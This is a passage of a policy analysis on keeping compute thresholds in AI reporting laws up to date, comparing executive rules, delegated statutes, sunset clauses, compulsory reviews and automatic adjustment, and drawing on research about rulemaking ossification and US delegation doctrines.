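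*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers every notice-and-comment rule that Interior Department agencies proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990, and compares the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years after. The agencies still issued historically large numbers of rules in the later period, and relatively quickly, so Yackee and Yackee consider the evidence that ossification is a serious or widespread problem fairly weak. Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, rejects their choice of data, period and method and concludes that nothing in the study undermines the thesis. One department's record may also be a poor guide to a national security rule on a contested technology.

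Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary with the kind of rule. In *Ossification's Demise*, Johnson finds that Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules from 2001 to 2005 generally took 1.5 to 2 years to finalise, and that the strictest procedures added little time. He warns that the figure could be low because the agency avoided rulemaking on its most contentious subjects. Legal Planet's *the slow pace of rulemaking* (2016) reports almost five years for economically significant rules that involved both an early call for comments and an analysis of the effect on small organisations. The extra steps may have caused the delay, or agencies may have used them for rules that were already difficult.

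Changing one number should be simpler than writing a new pollution standard. Still, if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times as large after 18 months and 25 times as large after two years. If they only double each year, they will be 2.8 to 4 times as large over the same period, and a threshold could remain workable.

Agencies often revise their rules. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) traced 183 rules from the EPA, OSHA and the FCC and found 462 later revisions. The agencies had revised 73% of the original rules at least once, according to a review in the Yale Journal on Regulation, and some changes began before the rule took effect.

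These revisions are encouraging for anyone who wants an adaptable threshold, but regulated companies prompted many of them, and agencies often made them without public comment. Companies above a compute threshold have an interest in raising it, while few organised groups would gain from lowering it. An agency that responds mainly to complaints may therefore be quick to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

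In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and found that their agencies issue many rules. This suggests that a state legislature could reasonably let an agency set a compute threshold, although California, New York and Illinois have chosen not to.

### How the existing schemes compare

| Scheme | Who can change the number | Direction | How fast | Who can end the duty | So far |
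|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Commerce | Either | More than ten months to a proposal, never final | Any later president | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US investment rule | Treasury | Either | 446 days from order to first final rule | Congress, for the programme as a whole | Treasury has proposed dropping the compute thresholds |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Either | Three to six months for objections, plus drafting | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Unchanged, under review |
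| South Korea | President, after the cabinet deliberates | Either | About two months | National Assembly | Unchanged |
| California | Legislature | Either | A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028 | Legislature, or Congress by preemption | Unchanged, first review due by January 2027 |
| New York and Illinois | Legislatures | Either | New York replaced its act in 98 days, on terms settled beforehand | Legislatures, or Congress by preemption | In force from January 2027 |
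| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce official | Up only | At least 180 days after a final rule | Congress | Not passed |

No executive body in the table appears to have changed a compute threshold already in force. The schemes are young, so this is weak evidence that such bodies will fail to act, but the adaptability of delegated thresholds is still untested. Legislatures have sometimes acted faster than the theory predicts, as New York's did when it replaced its act.

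Although the investment programme now rests on a statute, the Treasury's proposal would still end its notices for AI. A statute meant to keep reports coming therefore has to protect the reporting duty explicitly.

### A worked comparison with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to compare three designs for a reporting duty that a government wants to keep for eight years. A threshold "fits" when it covers roughly the right models, and it does so for three years after it is set, so updates are due at the end of years three and six. The comparison counts the years in which each design has both a duty in force and a threshold that fits.

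1. **A statute that the legislature never amends.** The number fits for the first three years and then goes stale, which gives 3 fitting years.
2. **An executive rule.** Officials make every update on time, but a new government repeals the rule at the end of year four with probability r. The rule gives 8 fitting years if it survives and 4 if it doesn't, so the expected number is 8(1 − r) + 4r = 8 − 4r.
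3. **A statute with a delegated number.** The duty lasts all eight years, and the agency makes each due update with probability u. The first update is worth three fitting years and the second is worth two, so the expected number is 3 + 3u + 2u = 3 + 5u.

If the chance of repeal is 50%, the executive rule fits for 6 years on average. The delegated statute does better only if 3 + 5u is greater than 6, which means the agency must make more than 60% of its updates (u > 0.6). In general, u must exceed 1 − 0.8r, where r is the chance of repeal. The agency must make more than 80% of its updates if the chance of repeal is 25%, and more than 40% if it is 75%.

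Even if repeal is certain, the executive rule gives four fitting years, compared with three for the unamended statute. That result depends heavily on when repeal comes, and Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. If repeal came after 1.2 years instead of four, the rule would give only 1.2 fitting years if repeal were certain and 4.6 if the chance of repeal were 50%. In the 50% case, the delegated statute would give more fitting years than the rule if u exceeded 0.32.

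The comparison also counts a stale threshold as worthless, which understates the value of statutes. A threshold that is too low still produces reports on the largest models, along with some unnecessary ones, whereas a repealed duty produces none. If a year with a stale threshold is worth half a year with a fitting one, the unamended statute scores 5.5 and the delegated statute 5.5 + 2.5u. The executive rule still scores 6 at a 50% chance of repeal, so the delegated statute scores higher if u is above 0.2.

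If the agency makes every update but is always a year late, the delegated statute's threshold fits for 6 years instead of 8. The agency can avoid this loss by starting work on each update before the current threshold becomes outdated.

The example leaves out other things that matter:

- A statute may take years to pass, or fail, while an executive order can start the process at once.
- Executive officials may also miss updates. Order 14110 told Commerce to replace its interim numbers, and it had not done so before the revocation.
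- An agency could use a delegated power to set the number so high that nobody has to report.
- Continuous records may be worth more than the same number of separate years.
- Repeal is a gain if the duty turns out to be useless.

None of these has an obvious value, so the example can't determine which design a real legislature should choose. It shows that the case for a delegated statute depends mostly on whether the agency will do the updating, which lawmakers can influence through deadlines and staffing.

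### What US courts let Congress delegate

*Loper Bright* ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The agency's reading now prevails only as far as it persuades the judge.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a case about motors. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which the department defined in 2010 as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 the court upheld the definition because it found the statute unclear and the department's definition reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading fits the statute better, unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the definition to the department.

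An agency that defined "frontier model" on its own initiative would run the same risk. Congress can remove most of it by expressly authorizing a named agency to define the term and update the definition. But if the statute only lets officials revise a compute figure, they may have no power to switch to another measure when compute stops being a good one. Courts would also defer less to a president who again relied on the Defense Production Act to demand reports, since judges would decide for themselves whether "national defense" covers the safety of commercial AI.

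A broader grant of authority is subject to the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it can claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance.

The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes a hypothetical statute that requires frontier model developers to obtain licences and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security set and update the "technical conditions". For ten years the bureau bases these conditions on compute. Then developers learn to build very capable systems with little compute, and the bureau adds a capability test. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised this. A reporting duty would probably be safer than this licensing scheme, because filing a notice costs a company little and does not stop it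 from training or selling a model.

The nondelegation doctrine is a smaller obstacle. It forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power, but a statute complies if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted very vague principles, and as of late 2024 the Supreme Court had struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. A statute that lets an agency set the compute threshold, and states the purpose and criteria for doing so, would have a good chance of surviving even that test.

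These doctrines apply to federal agencies. State courts, the EU and South Korea each follow their own rules on what a legislature may delegate.

### A delegated number within limits

Express delegation therefore looks like the best basis for a US threshold, and the objections to it are mostly practical. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for the group advising California's governor, lists three: sudden changes make it hard for companies to plan, an agency may stretch the law far beyond what legislators intended, and a state agency may lack the staff or knowledge to choose a good threshold.

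They recommend predictable reviews, a designated agency with enough expertise and data, and a purpose clause that limits future changes. Such a clause might let updates cover only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. They say the final version of SB 1047 allowed no updates except for inflation, but this overlooks that the bill let a state agency set the compute thresholds from 2027.

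A numerical band would be stricter than a purpose clause. A statute could, for example, set the initial threshold at 10^26 operations and let the agency move it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. The lower limit would protect universities and small companies, and the upper limit would stop a hostile administration from raising the threshold so high that no one has to report. The legislature would still have to revise the band if training methods changed enough, but less often than it would have to revise a single figure.

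The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that legal definitions of frontier models may diverge further over time. If regulators in the EU, South Korea and the United States use delegated powers to revise their thresholds on separate schedules, a developer will have to track all of them. That burden seems acceptable if the developer only has to file a short notice.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause requires supporters of a reporting duty to assemble a majority to keep it, whereas under a permanent statute opponents must assemble one to repeal it. Gersen notes that blocking a renewal is easier than repealing a law, but a temporary law is probably easier to pass in the first place. He finds that neither kind of law clearly takes less political effort overall. The main effect of a sunset clause is to move effort from the present legislature to a later one.

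Temporary legislation is an old idea. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* 26 that this would force Congress to debate the need for an army regularly and in public. Gersen also warns that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary, and that if the first decision was right, a sunset clause only gives opponents an easy chance to end the law. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

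*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal of temporary laws and concludes that it depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply after expiry. If the expiry of a federal reporting law would bring displaced state laws back into force, companies that dislike those laws would have a reason to support renewal. If no other rules would apply, opponents of reporting requirements could let the federal law expire.

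Sunset clauses are also too slow to keep a compute threshold current. State sunset cycles in the United States typically last four to twelve years and usually include a review by legislative staff or auditors (Mercatus Center, 2015). Over four years, the compute used in training runs grows 16-fold if it doubles annually and 625-fold if it grows fivefold annually. A sunset of that length could prompt a legislature to consider whether the reporting duty is still worth having, but the threshold needs review much sooner.

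For a reporting duty, the danger of an accidental lapse probably outweighs the benefit. The Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025 despite wide support. If a reporting duty lapsed for a few months, an entire training run could go unreported.

### Compulsory review

Under a compulsory review, reviewers must reconsider the threshold, but the reporting duty itself is not at risk. The reviewers may have no power to change the threshold, however. In California, for example, officials can only make recommendations.

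The review becomes much stronger if the reviewing body can also change the number and has a deadline. By statute, Congress can order an agency to issue a final rule by a set date, shorten or remove the comment period, and exempt the rule from White House regulatory review, which typically adds several months for significant rules. These measures would raise u in the worked example. They would also give companies and the public less time to point out mistakes, so it would make sense to limit the fast procedure to changes within a band and require full comment for a new measure.

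### Automatic adjustment

A threshold can also change without anyone amending it. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. As methods improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less and less compute, while the level of capability it required stayed the same.

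The cost test that later replaced the capability test would also have adjusted automatically, but in the opposite direction, exempting large models as computing became cheaper. The capability test responds better to risk, but a developer planning a training run in 2030 would have had to guess how its model would compare with those of 2024.

Another approach defines the frontier by what regulators already know. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical counts as "new" until it is on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances made in the country. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models and stop covering them once officials understood their capabilities and risks. Someone would still have to decide when a model was familiar enough, so changes to the law's scope would be only partly automatic.

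### Powers to move the number one way

A power only to raise a compute threshold, like the one in section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, guards against overreach but makes a mistaken increase hard to reverse. It also allows change only in the direction companies will already be pushing.

If officials could only lower the threshold, they could respond to dangerous small models but never exempt harmless large ones, and the number of reports would keep growing. A power to move the threshold in either direction within a band protects small developers as firmly as an upward-only power, provided Congress sets the lower limit with them in mind. If Congress insists on allowing only increases, it could at least have each one expire after two years unless the agency renews it, so that the threshold returns to its earlier level.
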